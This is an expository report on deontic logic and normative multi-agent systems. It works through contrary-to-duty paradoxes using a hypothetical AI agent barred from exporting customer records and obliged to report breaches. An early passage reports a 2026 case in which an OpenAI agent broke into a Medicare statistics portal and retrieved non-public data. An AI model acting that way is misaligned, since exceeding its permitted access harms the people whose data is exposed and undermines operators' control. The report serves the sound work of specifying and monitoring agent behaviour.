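# Deontic logic and norm-governed multi-agent systems for specifying what AI agents must do

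## What a norm is, and why breaking it does not cancel it

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from statements about them. Philosophers developed it mainly for morality and law, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) also counts business organisations and security systems among its practical subjects. Computer scientists later applied it to normative multi-agent systems, in which software agents act under explicit rules they can break, and there is some means of detecting and responding to breaches. Both fields are relevant to writing down what an AI agent must do in a form precise enough for a program to check.

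A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. The easiest way to tell norms from other rules in software is to look at what happens after a breach. An ordinary system constraint in railway signalling, for example, is that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. An engineer who puts this into a specification is claiming that it holds on every run of the system. A single run with two trains on one stretch makes the claim false. The system has then failed its specification, and the constraint doesn't cover what should happen next.

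The rule "the driver must not pass a red signal" still stands when a driver passes one. The breach doesn't refute the rule, and if the rule no longer held, there would be nothing to blame the driver for. The breach also brings other rules into effect, which require the driver to stop the train, call the signaller and file a report.

A constraint behaves like a statement of necessity, and a norm behaves like a statement of obligation. If p is necessary, then p is true, so the principle □p → p is sound, where □p means "necessarily p". The matching principle for obligation, "if p is obligatory, then p is true", is false because people violate obligations. Suppose a designer confuses the two and writes "the agent never exports records" as a fact about the system, and the log then shows an export. The specification and the log now contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows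 from a contradiction, including every possible answer to what the agent should do next.

The question can arise in practice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, according to documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

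No rule settled when OpenAI had to report the breach, and the company offered two views of when a duty to report falls due. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was at their discretion. The Australian government plans to make reporting mandatory in a bill in 2027.

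Anyone drafting that duty has to decide whether the deadline runs from the breach or from its discovery. A deadline a few days after the breach would have passed in June, weeks before OpenAI's security team had any record of the incident. The drafter also has to decide whether a notice counts as given when the company sends it or when somebody reads it. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where, according to Information Age, it sat for almost 36 hours before agency staff began to deal with it.

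### Obligation, permission and prohibition in symbols

Let p stand for any statement, such as "the agent deletes its temporary files". Op means "it is obligatory that p", Pp means "it is permissible that p", and Fp means "it is forbidden that p". Any one of the three is enough to define the others. If we start from O and write ¬ for "not", Pp is ¬O¬p (there is no duty to avoid p) and Fp is O¬p (there is a duty to avoid p). Permission in this scheme is only the absence of a contrary duty.

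The benchmark system is standard deontic logic (SDL), which interprets norms using possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. For any given world, some worlds are acceptable, or ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world happens in them. In the given world, p is obligatory (Op) when it holds in all of these acceptable worlds, permitted (Pp) when it holds in at least one, and forbidden (Fp) when it holds in none. SDL allows for violations because the actual world need not be one of its own acceptable worlds, so Op can be true here while p is false. SDL requires only that every world have at least one acceptable world.

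Two axioms, added to ordinary propositional logic, carry most of the content:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

K passes duties along a conditional. If it ought to be that the agent logs the access whenever it opens a customer file, and it ought to open the file, then it ought to log the access. D rules out conflict: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The proof of D takes only a few steps. Suppose Op and O¬p were both true. Then p would hold in every acceptable world, and so would ¬p. But there is at least one acceptable world, and p and ¬p would both have to hold in it, which is impossible. (SDL also has a rule that makes every theorem obligatory. Few logicians defend it on its merits; it is there mostly for technical convenience.)

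D rules out conflicting obligations, which makes it less harmless than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who promises one friend to be at a meeting and promises another to stay away from it. People do this and seem to end up with two real obligations that clash, but in SDL the description of their situation is a contradiction. The same problem arises when an operator gives an agent two incompatible instructions.

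In 1937 Jørgen Jørgensen raised a dilemma about whether norms can have a logic. On the usual view, only true or false statements can follow from one another, and commands are neither. A common reply separates a norm from a normative proposition, which is a statement about what a norm requires or permits. When the authority that runs a car park tells a driver "you may park here for one hour", the words create a permission. A passer-by who says the same thing is reporting a permission that already exists, and the report can be true or false. Some philosophers think a single utterance can do both. The distinction is useful for software in any case. A security officer who adopts a policy creates norms, while a program that outputs "the agent must send a notice by 11:00" reports a norm and may be mistaken.

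Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found another way to define obligation, and Anderson's version is closer to what someone checking a log would want. He added a constant s, which can be read as "some normative demand has been violated", and defined Op as □(¬p → s), meaning that necessarily, if p fails, there has been a violation. Anderson first thought of s as something like liability to a sanction. His definition makes violation a fact about the state of the world. Its drawback for a specification is that s is a single flag, so it does not distinguish an agent that broke one rule and then made amends from an agent that broke one rule after another.

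### From von Wright's paper to software agents

Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926, but it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. Nobody can break a norm in such a system, so it cannot describe norms. According to McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper essentially inaugurated the field. Von Wright worked from an analogy with the logic of necessity and possibility, and standard deontic logic (SDL) grew out of the same analogy.

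In 1963 Roderick Chisholm, one of the first philosophers to study duties that arise from wrongdoing, found a problem that still affects SDL. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when the agent has violated another duty, called the primary obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of library users, who ought to return books by the due date but must pay a fine if they don't. Law and morality need such duties because people do neglect their primary ones, and it still matters what they do next.

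The puzzle has four sentences, and the encyclopedia's version, based on a 1996 one by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, uses a promise. You ought to keep your promise to help a friend on Friday. If you keep it, you ought not to apologise on Saturday. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise. You don't keep it. The situation is ordinary, but logicians have been trying since the puzzle first appeared to find formulas that capture all four sentences without a contradiction or some other absurdity.

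The problem also arises in software. A designer who runs agents built by different people, or agents whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, cannot assume that they will all obey, and so needs rules that still apply to the ones that don't. Much of the work on normative multi-agent systems starts from this need. The field's growth is hard to measure, but its biennial conference, DEON, gives a rough idea, having reached its sixteenth meeting by 2023. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, describe the conference's purpose as linking the formal study of norms with computer science and artificial intelligence, as well as with linguistics, philosophy, organisation theory and law. This is evidence of steady scholarly interest, but it doesn't show that anybody deployed the results.

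### An agent that must not export customer records

The example that runs through the rest of this report has the same shape as the promise. A company gives an AI agent access to its customer database. Let e stand for "the agent exports customer records without approval" and n for "the agent sends a breach notice to the security officer". There are four rules:

1. The agent must not do e.
2. If it has not done e, it must not do n. (No false alarms.)
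3. If it does e, it must do n within 60 minutes.
4. Approval permits export.

Rule 1 is the primary obligation and rule 3 is the contrary-to-duty obligation. The clock in rule 3 starts at the export, which is reasonable here because the same agent must export and report. n counts as done when the agent sends the notice. The Medicare case would need at least a different starting point for the clock.

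A trace, or run, is the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and events. These five will come up again:

| Trace | Events | On an ordinary reading of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | No export, no notice | The agent breaks no rule |
| B | Unapproved export at 10:00, notice at 10:40 | The agent breaks rule 1 and fulfils rule 3 |
| C | Unapproved export at 10:00, no notice | The agent breaks rule 1 at 10:00 and rule 3 at 11:00 |
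| D | Approval at 9:50, export at 10:00 | The agent breaks no rule, and owes no notice |
| E | Unapproved exports at 10:00 and 10:30, one notice at 10:40 | The agent breaks rule 1 twice; whether one notice is enough for both exports is open |

B and C are identical up to 10:39 and differ after that. At 10:39, the agent in each has violated one duty, and a second duty is in force with time left to fulfil it. Any company would want to tell the two agents apart, and a specification that cannot do so defeats the purpose of rule 3.

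A check of rule 2 has to consider earlier events, because the rule forbids a notice unless an unapproved export has come before it. Suppose a program instead checks the rule moment by moment, as "whenever e is not happening, n is not happening either". At 10:40 in trace B no export is happening, so the program would report the notice as a false alarm, even though rule 3 requires the agent to send it.

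SDL has no means of expressing "before" or "within 60 minutes". The usual tool for the order of events is linear temporal logic, LTL, which computer scientists use to specify and check how programs behave over time. Its formulas are true or false at positions along a trace. Two operators are enough for now:

- G p, "always p", is true at a position when p holds there and at every later position.
- F p, "eventually p", is true at a position when p holds there or at some later position. (Deontic logicians use the same letter for prohibition; the context tells them apart.)

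With these, G ¬e means that no unapproved export ever happens. It is true on A and D and false on B, C and E. The formula G(e → F n) means that every unapproved export is eventually followed by a notice. It is correctly true on B and false on C, but it would also be true if the notice were sent a year late. Timed versions of the logic add a bound, so that F≤60 n means "n within the next 60 minutes". The bounded formula is true on trace E, since 10:40 is within an hour of both exports. Choosing this formula therefore settles, in the agent's favour, the question that the wording of the rules left open.

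We can join the two formulas into one specification, G ¬e and G(e → F≤60 n). If the first part is true, e never occurs, so the second part is automatically true. The joint specification is therefore equivalent to G ¬e alone. The reporting rule adds nothing, and B and C both come out as false. As with constraints, the specification no longer separates a good response from a bad one after the breach.

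An engineer could fairly reply that we can check the two formulas separately and keep both results. Whether a logic of norms needs to do more than that is disputed, and a later section discusses it. SDL has a symbol for duty, which LTL lacks. But under the most direct translation of rules 1 to 3 (leaving out the deadline), an unapproved export gives the agent both a duty to send the notice and a duty not to send it, which axiom D forbids.

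## Testing a set of rules against the known paradoxes

The contradiction in the export rules takes only a few lines to prove. We can leave out the 60-minute deadline, and also rule 4, since e already stands for an export without approval. The other rules become O¬e (no export), O(¬e → ¬n) (no false alarms) and e → On (report an export). Add the fact that an export has happened, as in traces B, C and E:

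| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬e | Rule 1 |
| 2 | O(¬e → ¬n) | Rule 2 |
| 3 | e → On | Rule 3 |
| 4 | e | The log |
| 5 | O¬e → O¬n | Line 2, by axiom K |
| 6 | O¬n | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | On | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬O¬n | Line 7, by axiom D |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. In Chisholm's original example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but ought not to tell them if he doesn't go.

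The problem is already in the rules, although it doesn't appear until the agent exports something (line 4). Line 6 doesn't depend on the log, and axiom D turns O¬n into ¬On. Rule 3 then implies ¬e, because e would imply On. The three rules therefore prove, without any evidence from the log, that the agent has made no unapproved export. A set of norms shouldn't be able to settle a question of fact. The designer wrote rule 1 as a norm, but in this logic the three rules together make it a constraint again.

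The rules are consistent with the facts of traces A and D, so a test suite of well-behaved runs would never expose the fault. To find it, a tester has to add a violation to the rules and check what follows.

### Quick repairs and what they break

The simplest repair is to give up axiom D, which some philosophers would reject anyway because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. Without D, the proof stops at line 7 and there is no contradiction. But On and O¬n can then both be true only if there are no acceptable worlds. In that case every statement is trivially true in all acceptable worlds, so everything is both obligatory and forbidden. For example, after one unapproved export, the agent ought to delete the customer database and ought not to delete it.

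Logicians call this deontic explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it affects every "normal" modal logic, meaning any logic that has axiom K and makes all theorems obligatory. Logicians are still working on it, for instance in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection to dropping D: the pair On and O¬n is the wrong answer even without an explosion. An agent that has exported records faces no dilemma about the notice and should send it.

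A designer could instead keep SDL and change one of the formulas. The direct translation puts O in front of the whole conditional in rule 2 but only in front of the second half in rule 3, which looks like a slip. Rewriting rule 3, the reporting rule, as O(e → n) removes the contradiction but makes the rule redundant. By rule 1, no acceptable world contains an export, and in a world without an export "if e then n" is automatically true. O(e → n) therefore follows from O¬e, and adding it to the specification changes nothing. By the same reasoning, rule 1 implies that if the agent exports records it ought to wipe its log. O¬n also still follows from rules 1 and 2, and no rule now conflicts with it, so an agent that has just exported customer records would have a duty not to report the export.

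Or we can change the false-alarm rule, to ¬e → O¬n. Many programmers would write the rules this way without thinking about it: if there has been no export, forbid the notice, and if there has been one, require it. On trace B this gives On and no O¬n, which is correct. The formal objection is that once e is true, ¬e → O¬n follows from it by propositional logic, as does ¬e → anything. A sentence of company policy has become a logical consequence of the agent's misbehaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the repair on this ground, since nobody thinks that "if you keep your promise, don't apologise" follows from your breaking the promise. (Changing both formulas makes both redundant, and then the agent has no duty about the notice either way after an export.)

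An engineer may not care much about redundancy, since the rule has its effect on traces without an export and isn't needed after one. But this repair has another problem that an engineer should care about.

### The pragmatic oddity

With the false-alarm rule rewritten, O¬e and On are both true on trace B. That seems fine, since the agent ought not to have exported the records and now ought to report that it did. In SDL, however, two obligations always combine into one. No acceptable world contains an export, and every acceptable world contains a notice, so we get:

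O(¬e ∧ n)

A set of rules can imply that an agent ought to export nothing and, in the same situation, report an export. Prakken and Sergot drew attention to this result, known as the pragmatic oddity. It isn't a contradiction, so a consistency check won't find it.

Whether deriving O(¬e ∧ n) does any harm depends on how a program uses derived obligations. A monitor that checked this obligation would report a violation on trace B whether or not the notice went out, because ¬e is already false. It would again fail to distinguish B from C. A planner that steered the agent towards the acceptable worlds would lead it to file false breach reports.

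The oddity also appears in more elaborate systems. In 1985 Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn gave each world two sets of alternatives, ideal and sub-ideal, which removes the contradiction from Chisholm's example. But *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) explains that in every ideal alternative the man then goes to help his neighbour, has a duty to say that he is coming, and doesn't say it.

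### Forrester, Ross and free choice permission

Several other puzzles come from a principle often called inheritance, under which Oq follows from Op whenever q follows logically from p. The principle holds in SDL because q must be true in any acceptable world where p is true.

In James Forrester's 1984 gentle murderer paradox, Smith must not kill Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. For our agent, the corresponding clause would be "if the agent exports records, it must export them in encrypted form". Let x stand for an encrypted export. If e is true, the clause gives Ox. An encrypted export is an export, so x implies e, and by inheritance Ox gives Oe, a duty to export customer records. In SDL this contradicts rule 1. It would be a bad result even in a logic that tolerated the contradiction, because a policy engine that looked up the agent's duties would find an order to export, derived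 from a clause meant to limit the damage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about logics designed for conditional duties. If the fact that the agent will export is enough to trigger the clause, then an agent that has only planned the export, and could still cancel it, already has a duty to carry it out in encrypted form.

Ross's paradox, from a 1941 paper by Alf Ross, arises because "send the notice" logically implies "send the notice or delete the log". A duty to do the first therefore yields a duty to do one or the other, which the agent can fulfil by deleting the log. A program that scored agents on how many of their derived duties they had fulfilled would give an agent a point for deleting the log, even if it never sent the notice.

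Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle of 1958 also arises from inheritance. If the agent ought to notify customers whose records have leaked, then inheritance implies that the records ought to have leaked.

Free choice permission is a puzzle about the word "or". Suppose a policy reads "the agent may copy the file to the Frankfurt server or the Dublin server". Most people would conclude that either server is allowed. In SDL the permission is P(f ∨ d), which is true as long as some acceptable world contains at least one of the two copies, so neither Pf nor Pd follows. A policy engine that ran on SDL could not approve a copy to Frankfurt from this sentence alone.

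The obvious fix for the free choice permission paradox, adding the axiom P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), makes everything permissible if anything is, so nothing can be obligatory. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the derivation. By inheritance, if p is permissible then so is "p or q", for any q. The new axiom then makes q permissible by itself. For example, if an agent may read the help pages, then it may read the help pages or export customer records, and the axiom then lets it export customer records. It is much safer to write Pp and Pq on separate lines.

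### Is the fault in the logic or in the translation?

Some philosophers think that puzzles like these show only that people translate English into logic badly. Their case is strongest for Ross's paradox, which Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attribute to an elementary confusion and Hector-Neri Castañeda to the way we talk. Someone who knew that John ought to mail a letter would not say merely that he ought to mail it or burn it. On this view, the weaker statement is true but sounds wrong because it is an odd thing to say, and burning the letter still leaves John's real duty unfulfilled.

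These puzzles all appear to depend on inheritance, so the natural response is to reject it, as several logics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do. Without inheritance, though, a duty to send a notice with a timestamp would no longer imply a duty to send a notice.

For software, I think the practical question is which obligations the program uses. Castañeda's point about talk doesn't help here, since a theorem prover doesn't omit a conclusion just because it would be odd to say. Ross's paradox is not a problem for a monitor that checks only the norms as written, but it is a risk for a system that derives further duties and passes them to a planner.

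Translation only partly solves the gentle murderer. The company's rule could be read as saying that any exported file must be encrypted, which doesn't imply that a file should be exported, so the agent is no longer required to export. But the formula for this reading is O(e → c), where c means that the file is encrypted, and it follows from O¬e in the same way as the rewritten reporting rule did. The encryption clause therefore adds nothing to the ban on exporting.

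Castañeda also translated Chisholm's example, using different symbols for actions that somebody ought to do ("to go") and statements about the circumstances ("he goes"). Kjos-Hanssen objects that the puzzle can arise without actions. In a version by Prakken and Sergot, there ought to be no dog, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. Both duties are about how things should be, so Castañeda's distinction doesn't remove the problem.

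The last resort is to say that Chisholm's four sentences are inconsistent, or that one of them is redundant, despite appearances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we have no independent reason to believe this. Some people may be muddled when they talk about duties after a wrong, but the problem remains if even one set of such sentences is consistent. The export rules look like such a set, since a company could adopt them and trace B could then happen. Deontic logicians largely agree that SDL cannot faithfully express the reporting rule.

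### A checklist

In 1996 José Carmo and Andrew Jones set out what any adequate formalisation of such rules should achieve. Kjos-Hanssen describes seven requirements from that paper, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nine from their later work. We can turn all nine into checks on the export rules:

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The sentences are consistent | Add e to the rules. No contradiction should follow. |
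| None of them is redundant | Remove each sentence in turn and try to derive it from the rest. The attempt should fail. |
| The method also works where time and action play no part | Try a pair of duties that apply at the same moment (see below). |
| Both conditionals have the same form | Rules 2 and 3 should fit one template. |
| Actual duties are derivable | After an export, "send the notice" should follow. |
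| Ideal duties are derivable | After an export, "ideally, no export and no notice" should still follow. |
| Violations are expressible | Some formula should be true on B, C and E, where the agent broke rule 1, and false on A and D. |
| There is no pragmatic oddity | O(¬e ∧ n) should not follow. |
| The form of each sentence doesn't depend on the others | Repeal rule 1. Nobody should have to rewrite rule 3. |

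Some of these seem unimportant until a policy changes. Rule 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation only because rule 1 forbids the export. If the company repealed rule 1 but still wanted a notice after every export, it could keep the wording of rule 3, so the formula should stay the same too. Carmo and Jones similarly argued that if contrary-to-duty rules had a special form, a sentence's logical form would depend on which duties were in force at the time.

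One more rule makes the difference between actual and ideal duties easier to see. Suppose an agent that misses the reporting deadline must suspend its own access to the database. On trace C, the agent's actual duty is at first not to export, then from 10:00 to 11:00 to send the notice, and after that to suspend its access. Its ideal duty throughout is not to export and not to send a notice. Carmo and Jones made actual duties depend on what can no longer be avoided, so the duty to suspend access applies only once the missed deadline is a settled fact.

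The check without time matters because attaching times to the duties can separate them in the export example, where the notice comes after the export, but not in every case. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which translates norms into a logic-programming language, points out that this approach doesn't work for versions like the dog and the sign. An agent's version would be "there must be no customer records in the shared folder" and "if there are any, the folder must carry a warning label". The label is due while the records are there, so times can't separate the two duties.

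Carmo and Jones's list doesn't cover the inheritance puzzles, so a tester should add them. The encryption clause should not produce a duty to export. A duty to send the notice should not count as fulfilled when the agent deletes the log. Permission to use one of two servers should have the meaning the policy writer intended.

Software can help with these checks. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes how students can work through Chisholm's example with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, and see that the SDL versions are inconsistent or redundant. It also notes that the pattern occurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Logicians test their own proposals on examples like these. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) tests its system on Forrester's murderer and on a Chisholm example about a manager who ought to review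 a budget, and Guido Governatori constructed a privacy-law case to test temporal logic.

Passing a paradox test is weaker evidence than failing one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that different contrary-to-duty puzzles may need different solutions, so a formalism that handles the notice example correctly may still get the label example wrong.

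## Choosing a logic for duties that follow a violation

Trace C, with an unapproved export at 10:00 and no notice, is a good test for any replacement for SDL, because the agent's duties change twice along it. After the export it ought to send a notice, and after the missed deadline it ought to suspend its access to the database. A good logic gives the right duty at each stage, and at 11:30 we should still be able to derive that the agent has broken two rules. (From here on, n means "the agent sends a notice in time", so that ¬n becomes a settled fact at 11:00, and u means "the agent suspends its access".)

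SDL fails the test because it allows two ways of deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one. Factual detachment starts from a fact, here that the agent has exported records, so the reporting rule gives On. Deontic detachment starts from another duty, here that the agent ought not to export records, so the false-alarm rule gives O¬n. Each inference looks reasonable, but together they produce the contradiction.

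Dyadic deontic logic has a two-place operator for conditional duties, O(B/A), which means "B is obligatory given A". The export rules become O(¬e/⊤), O(¬n/¬e) and O(n/e). The symbol ⊤ stands for any trivially true statement, so O(¬e/⊤) is an unconditional ban. McNamara and Prakken point out that Chisholm's example is still inconsistent in this notation if both kinds of detachment hold without restriction.

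The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dilemma about factual detachment that J. van Eck described in 1982. If a conditional duty never led to an unconditional one, nobody would have a reason to take it seriously, but if it always did, some ordinary sets of rules would be contradictory. A logic for the export rules therefore has to restrict detachment without giving it up, and the main approaches differ in where they restrict it.

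### Ranking the outcomes

The best-known approach goes back to a 1969 paper by Bengt Hansson. It replaces SDL's division into acceptable and unacceptable worlds with a ranking from better to worse. O(B/A) is true when B holds in all of the best worlds where A holds. For the export rules, we can rank the four combinations of e and n:

| Rank | Outcome | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No export, no notice | A, D |
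| 2 | No export, but a notice (a false alarm) | None |
| 3 | Export, notice in time | B, and E if one notice is enough |
| 4 | Export, no notice | C |

The best outcome overall has no export, so O(¬e/⊤) is true. Of the two outcomes without an export, the better one has no notice, so O(¬n/¬e) is true. Of the two with an export, the better one has a notice, so O(n/e) is true. All three formulas are true in the same model, and none of them follows from the others.

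The rules determine only part of this ranking. Rank 1 has to come first, and a reported export has to rank above an unreported one, but the rules don't determine whether a reported export ranks above a false alarm, so the designer has to choose. If the reported export ranked higher, O(e/n) would be true, and an agent that had sent a false alarm would have a duty, given the notice, to export some records.

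Deontic detachment is valid here, but factual detachment is not. The ban and the false-alarm rule together imply O(¬n/⊤), an unconditional duty not to send a notice. This duty remains after an export, because O(n/e) describes the best worlds with an export, and the best worlds overall don't contain one. On trace C at 10:30, the agent still has unconditional duties not to export and not to send a notice.

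Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues for this reason that a consistent set of formulas is not enough. He separates three situations that people tend to confuse when they think about Chisholm's example. We can illustrate them with our agent:

- The agent has planned an export and can still cancel it. It ought to cancel, and it ought not to send a notice.
- The agent can no longer avoid the export, and we ask only what is best from here on. It ought to send a notice, and the ban has dropped out of the advice.
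- The agent has broken the ban, which still counts as its duty, and it ought to send a notice.

A ranking can represent the planned export, and it can represent the advice if we remove every world without an export. But the ban is then false, because every remaining world contains an export. Won concludes that "ought" can state either a rule, which still holds after a breach, or a judgement about what to do in the circumstances, which changes with the facts. He proposes a logic that treats the two kinds of statement differently.

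A designer who keeps the ranking can get a similar effect with two queries. Conditioning on ⊤ gives the rules that applied before any violation, and comparing them with the log shows the breach of the ban. Conditioning on the log gives the current duty. At 10:30 the log contains e, and O(n/e) is true. At 11:30 it contains e and ¬n, and a ranking that prefers suspended access in that case makes O(u/e ∧ ¬n) true. The second query also returns trivial duties, because O(A/A) is valid. For example, given an export, the agent "ought" to export. A program that reads duties off the ranking should discard anything already in the log.

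The ranking also makes it harder to extend a rule to special cases. In McNamara and Prakken's example, you should lend a salt shaker to someone who asks for it, but not if you know that it contains poison. So O(B/A) cannot imply O(B/A ∧ C) in general. The export rules also depend on this, because otherwise O(¬n/⊤) would imply O(¬n/e). However, most people would expect a ban on exports to cover exports on Sundays. In a ranked model it does so only if the best Sunday worlds contain no export, which a designer has to ensure.

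Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, tried to put the extension to special cases back as a rule of proof. They allowed it only where the duty could still be fulfilled in the special case, and found that Chisholm's contradiction returned. For our agent, the proof has four steps:

1. The ban and the false-alarm rule give O(¬e ∧ ¬n/⊤), by deontic detachment.
2. That implies O(¬n/⊤), if we drop half of the conjunction.
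3. An agent that has exported records can still stay silent, so we may extend the duty to that case: O(¬n/e).
4. This conflicts with O(n/e).

The mistake is in the order of the steps. Step 2 drops the information that the duty of silence belonged to a situation without an export. Van der Torre and Tan allow extensions to special cases only before any weakening, which rules out step 3. Nor can O(¬e ∧ ¬n/⊤) be extended to the case of an export before it is weakened, because an export already makes that obligation impossible to fulfil.

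Software for this family exists mainly as research on automated proof. Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's idea into a series of formal systems, and *Dyadic obligations* (2024) gives a proof method for the basic one, E, that also produces countermodels, which show a designer why a duty doesn't follow. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) translates E and two stronger systems into higher-order logic, which general-purpose proof assistants can handle. *LEGO-like Small-Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (2024) replaces any model of a set of formulas with one of limited size, which limits how far a program has to search. If the designer has already written out the ranking as a table, no proof is necessary, but the table doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no fact, so twenty facts give more than a million rows.

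### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who drew up the checklist, also proposed a logic to satisfy it. It keeps the dyadic operator for the rules and adds two kinds of unconditional duty, ideal (Oi) and actual (Oa). Both depend on what is fixed. For actual duties, this means what nobody can change given what the agents have decided. For ideal duties, it means what would have been so whatever the agents had decided.

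Factual detachment then derives Oa B from O(B/A) only if A is actually fixed, not merely true, and both B and ¬B are still open. On trace C at 10:30, the export is fixed and the notice is still open, so Oa n follows. At 11:00 the notice is no longer possible, so Oa n lapses. From then on e ∧ ¬n is fixed, and the agent has an actual duty to suspend its access. The agent could have decided not to export, so Oi(¬e ∧ ¬n) holds throughout, and comparing it with the log shows the violation. Oi ¬n and Oa n do not contradict each other because they use different operators.

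The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this satisfies all nine requirements but raises the question of which kind of duty should guide action. It can't be both, since no agent can stay silent and also report. If only ideal duties guide action, actual ones have no purpose, and an agent that has exported records gets no useful instruction. If only actual duties do, an agent could escape the ban by deciding to export. Suppose that at 9:50 the agent commits to a plan that includes an export. That decision makes the export actually fixed, so the agent's guiding duty is to send a notice, although it could still cancel the export.

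A reasonable response is for software to treat something as fixed only when it appears in the log, even if it is already in a plan. Another problem is harder to avoid because it comes from the mathematics.

Carmo and Jones use a function that lists, for each context, the propositions that are obligatory in it. They place several conditions on the function, which look harmless one at a time. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2017, proved that three of them together have an absurd consequence. In plain words, the three conditions are:

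- Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters.
- If Y is obligatory in a narrow context X, then "Y, or else not X" is obligatory in any wider context.
- A duty in one context remains a duty in any narrower context in which it is still possible to fulfil it.

Let w be any act that has nothing to do with exports, such as wiping the customer database. The ban on exports then leads to a duty to do w:

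1. ¬e is obligatory in general.
2. It is therefore obligatory in the narrower context "no export, or no wiping", where it is still possible.
3. Widening the context again makes "no export, or wiping" obligatory in general.
4. An agent that has exported records can still satisfy this by wiping the database, so the duty survives in the context of an export.
5. In that context, "no export, or wiping" amounts to wiping. Given an export, the agent ought to wipe the database.

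The same argument works for ¬w, so the agent also ought not to wipe it. This is a conditional form of the deontic explosion that follows from dropping axiom D in SDL. Carmo and Jones had answered an earlier version of the objection by weakening a condition that this proof doesn't use.

Kjos-Hanssen's suggested repair starts with a simpler function that picks out the ideal outcomes in each context. The standard for what is ideal may fall as the context narrows, but only when it has to. Such a function produces a preference ordering of the outcomes, so the repair brings Carmo and Jones's logic closer to Hansson's. Prakken and Sergot had argued that contrary-to-duty reasoning needs an ordering, while Carmo and Jones thought the key was what is settled. Kjos-Hanssen takes a middle position, in which the ordering is a by-product of settled facts.

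Carmo and Jones revised their logic in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, also by Kjos-Hanssen, derives a milder anomaly in the new version. The paper's example uses exam grades, but the same anomaly arises with incident reports. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, from best to worst: no export, an export with a notice in time, an export with a late notice, and an export with no notice. Given that one of the top two happens, the outcome ought to be no export. Given that one of the bottom two happens, it ought to be a late notice. In the revised logic, these two reasonable duties combine into a general duty that the outcome be either no export or a late notice. Once the agent has exported something, only a late notice can satisfy that duty, so the agent is obligated to report late even though it could still report on time.

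The same paper classifies every finite model of the strongest version of the 1997 system. Some models have no obligations, and others have only trivial ones. Each remaining model has a single forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it. This version can't represent our example, because rule 1 forbids two outcomes, the reported export and the unreported one.

Kjos-Hanssen checked all the mathematical claims with Lean, a proof assistant, so there is little chance of an error in the proofs. One can still dispute whether the conditions capture what Carmo and Jones had in mind. In a review quoted in the paper, Jaap Hage thought the whole enterprise could not be done in one logic, unless separate parts of that logic dealt with what is ideal and with what to do in the real world.

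### Norms as input-output pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It treats norms as something other than true or false statements, which avoids the difficulty that Jørgensen raised. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that x ought to be the case in situation a. The facts are the input, and the duties in force are the output. The export rules are:

(⊤, ¬e), (¬e, ¬n), (e, n)

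The simplest version of the logic outputs the second half of every pair whose first half follows from the facts, and the logical consequences of those second halves taken together. If the input is e, the first and last pairs apply, and the output contains ¬e and n. The facts are not part of the output, so the agent can have exported records while ¬e is a duty, without contradiction. If we wrote the ban as an ordinary implication, the same export would let us derive anything. However, the output does contain ¬e ∧ n, which is the pragmatic oddity.

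A stronger version uses the output as further input, which amounts to deontic detachment. Now ¬e is in the output, so the false-alarm pair also applies and adds ¬n. The output then contains both n and ¬n, and therefore every statement.

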